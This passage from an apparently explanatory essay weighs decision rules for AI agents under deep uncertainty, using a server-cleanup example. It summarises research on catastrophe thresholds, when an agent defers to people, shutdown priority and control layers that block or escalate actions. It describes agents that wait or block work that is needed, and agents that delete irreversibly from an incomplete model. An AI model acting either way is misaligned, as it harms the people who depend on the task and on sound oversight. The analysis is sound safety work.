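A better model would not settle what the agent should compare its results with. Instead of the best available action, Marklund and colleagues use the two reference points described earlier: the baseline value, from not deploying the agent, and the much lower orthogonal value, from events unrelated to what people want. They reject the worst possible outcome as the lower point, because only a malicious agent would aim for it and they are concerned with damage that an agent causes as a by-product. Performance V is "η-catastrophic" if

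V ≤ (1 − η) × baseline value + η × orthogonal value.

In the server example, suppose the baseline is 0, because the files would stay where they are, and a disk full of random data is worth −5,000. If η is 1 per cent, any performance of −50 or below counts as catastrophic to that degree.

The baseline is too low to be useful alone as an info-gap requirement. At a requirement of 0, the robustness is 0.08 for deleting, 0.58 for archiving and unlimited for waiting, so the agent waits. The agent will do nothing wherever doing nothing reproduces the baseline, because that meets the requirement however wrong the estimate is.

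The baseline works better as an RDM threshold that rules out harmful actions, after which the agent uses its estimate to choose among the rest. If the agent considers shares up to 0.5, the payoffs of archiving and waiting never fall below 0, and the agent archives because archiving has the higher predicted payoff. If it considers every share up to 1, archiving can fall to −40 and only waiting passes. If any result above −50 is allowed, archiving passes and deleting does not. That threshold is nearly the same as the one suggested earlier for robust satisficing. A designer can thus derive the threshold from the two reference points, though somebody still has to choose η and put a value on a ruined disk.

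The agent could also compare an action with the baseline in each future and record only the shortfall. The largest shortfall is 900 for deleting, 40 for archiving and 0 for waiting. Making the disk space more valuable does not reduce the 900, and adding actions does not change any of these numbers. A limit on this shortfall would therefore avoid both main problems with minimax regret.

The baseline can be hard to estimate, however, because it includes what people would have done without the agent. In a small example grid world from Marklund and colleagues, the baseline is worth about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the good state the world is already in and 3.7 from further improvements that people would make. On the server, the owner might have cleaned up by hand next week for a payoff of 40. If the owner instead leaves the job to an agent that only waits, the company is 30 worse off,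 although the agent has not damaged anything.

Marklund and colleagues also define performance as an average over the designer's uncertainty, which requires probabilities. A designer under deep uncertainty can use the paper's reference points but cannot calculate whether an agent is catastrophic by its definition.

### When an agent should defer

None of these rules can choose anything safer than the safest action available to the agent. If the server agent can only delete the files or wipe the disk, maximin selects deletion, while minimax regret, info-gap and the RDM count at a requirement of 50 all select wiping. The designers therefore have to give the agent a safe default and make sure the agent uses it.

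*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyses when an assistant would choose to defer to a person. The assistant shares the person's goals but has to learn them from the person's choices. It can act at once, do nothing, or defer by proposing an action that the person may block. Deferring is always optimal if the assistant is uncertain and the person never makes mistakes, and never optimal if the assistant is certain and the person sometimes makes mistakes. If the assistant is uncertain and the person sometimes makes mistakes, the assistant has to compare the expected payoffs.

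The same arithmetic applies to uncertainty about the files. In the earlier case, with a 98 per cent chance that nobody needs them and a 2 per cent chance that somebody needs them all, deleting at once has an expected payoff of 80. If the owner knows whether anyone needs them, asking first has an expected payoff of 98.2, because the owner blocks the deletion when the files are needed and the agent then gets 10. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the act of asking lowers the payoff by less than 18.2. If the owner gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, the expected payoff of asking falls to 87.6. At 20 per cent it falls to 76.9, which is worse than deleting at once.

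Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 such games. An assistant that used only its best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred. Assistants that tracked their uncertainty made near-optimal decisions, even with rough approximations. Benavoli and colleagues also prove that if asking has a cost, an assistant with no uncertainty never defers, even to a person who makes no mistakes.

The "incomplete preferences" in the title of Benavoli and colleagues' paper are the person's. An owner may be unable to compare freeing disk space with keeping a historical record. If a form forces the owner to choose anyway, the answer may vary from day to day. The assistant will then conclude that the owner is unreliable and have less reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say that two options are incomparable and having the assistant learn several sets of preferences. They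 also propose that an instruction to shut down should take strict priority over the task, so that no gain on the task can outweigh it.

An agent whose model leaves out the truth may not be uncertain about what is missing. If its model doesn't include links, for example, it has no reason to ask about them. Calculating the value of a question therefore fails where asking would help most, so some deferral has to come from fixed rules, such as asking before any large deletion.

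Two proposals from 2026 put such rules outside the agent's own calculation. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) describes a control layer that simulates each policy in many possible futures. A policy may run only if its chance of breaking a constraint and its average loss in the worst cases are both below set limits. The system can block or override policies that fail this test, or escalate the decision to people. This resembles the safety-first rule from the climate study and, like that rule, needs a probability distribution over futures. Duffey reports stress tests in which systems with equal predictive accuracy behaved very differently in rare bad cases. Such tests cover only the futures the simulator can generate.

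Jain (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, proposes a system that records the premises an action depends on and blocks any consequential action until the evidence for each premise meets a standard set by an expert. The expert can override the block, but the system logs the risk. In Jain's example, a pupil scores 85 per cent on physics drills but cannot explain the idea behind them. The assistant marks as contested the premise that good drill scores show understanding, and proposes a short test before the teacher moves on.

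In the server example, one premise would be that the delete command affects only the flagged folder. An agent that had to list this premise and support it with evidence might well find the link. But somebody has to think of the premise first, and constant checking takes a lot of resources, as Jain acknowledges. The paper makes testable predictions, such as faster decisions of equal quality, but does not test them.

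### When waiting does harm

Leaving a possible future out of the model can make waiting look safe, just as it can make deletion look safe. In the server example, waiting had a constant payoff of 10 because the table included no other events in the meantime. Suppose a growing log file will fill the disk at four in the morning and crash the server, for a payoff of −500, and the owner will not reply before nine. Either archiving or deleting would free enough space. If the agent's model includes the log file, the worst cases are −500 for waiting, −40 for archiving and −900 for deleting, so even maximin selects archiving. If the model leaves the log file out, the agent waits, because waiting still appears to guarantee a payoff of 10.

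Several of the approaches above do not allow for this. The mentor in Cohen and Hutter's setup chooses an action immediately, so deferring never causes a delay. Jain's system would block both archiving and deletion until somebody settled the premises, and no expert is available at four in the morning to override it.

Marklund and colleagues' baseline is too low in this case. Without the agent, the server would crash, so the baseline is −500. Deleting the files when somebody needs half of them yields −400, which counts as an improvement, although archiving them would have yielded 10. A designer who uses the baseline to rule out harmful actions should therefore add a separate limit on irreversible losses.

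The designer can also replace waiting with a default that is easy to undo and still deals with the emergency. If archiving a tenth of the flagged files would free enough space to last until morning, the agent could archive those and ask about the rest. By the payoff formula, this risks a loss of at most 4. The agent also needs a deadline for the owner's reply and instructions for what to do if none arrives.
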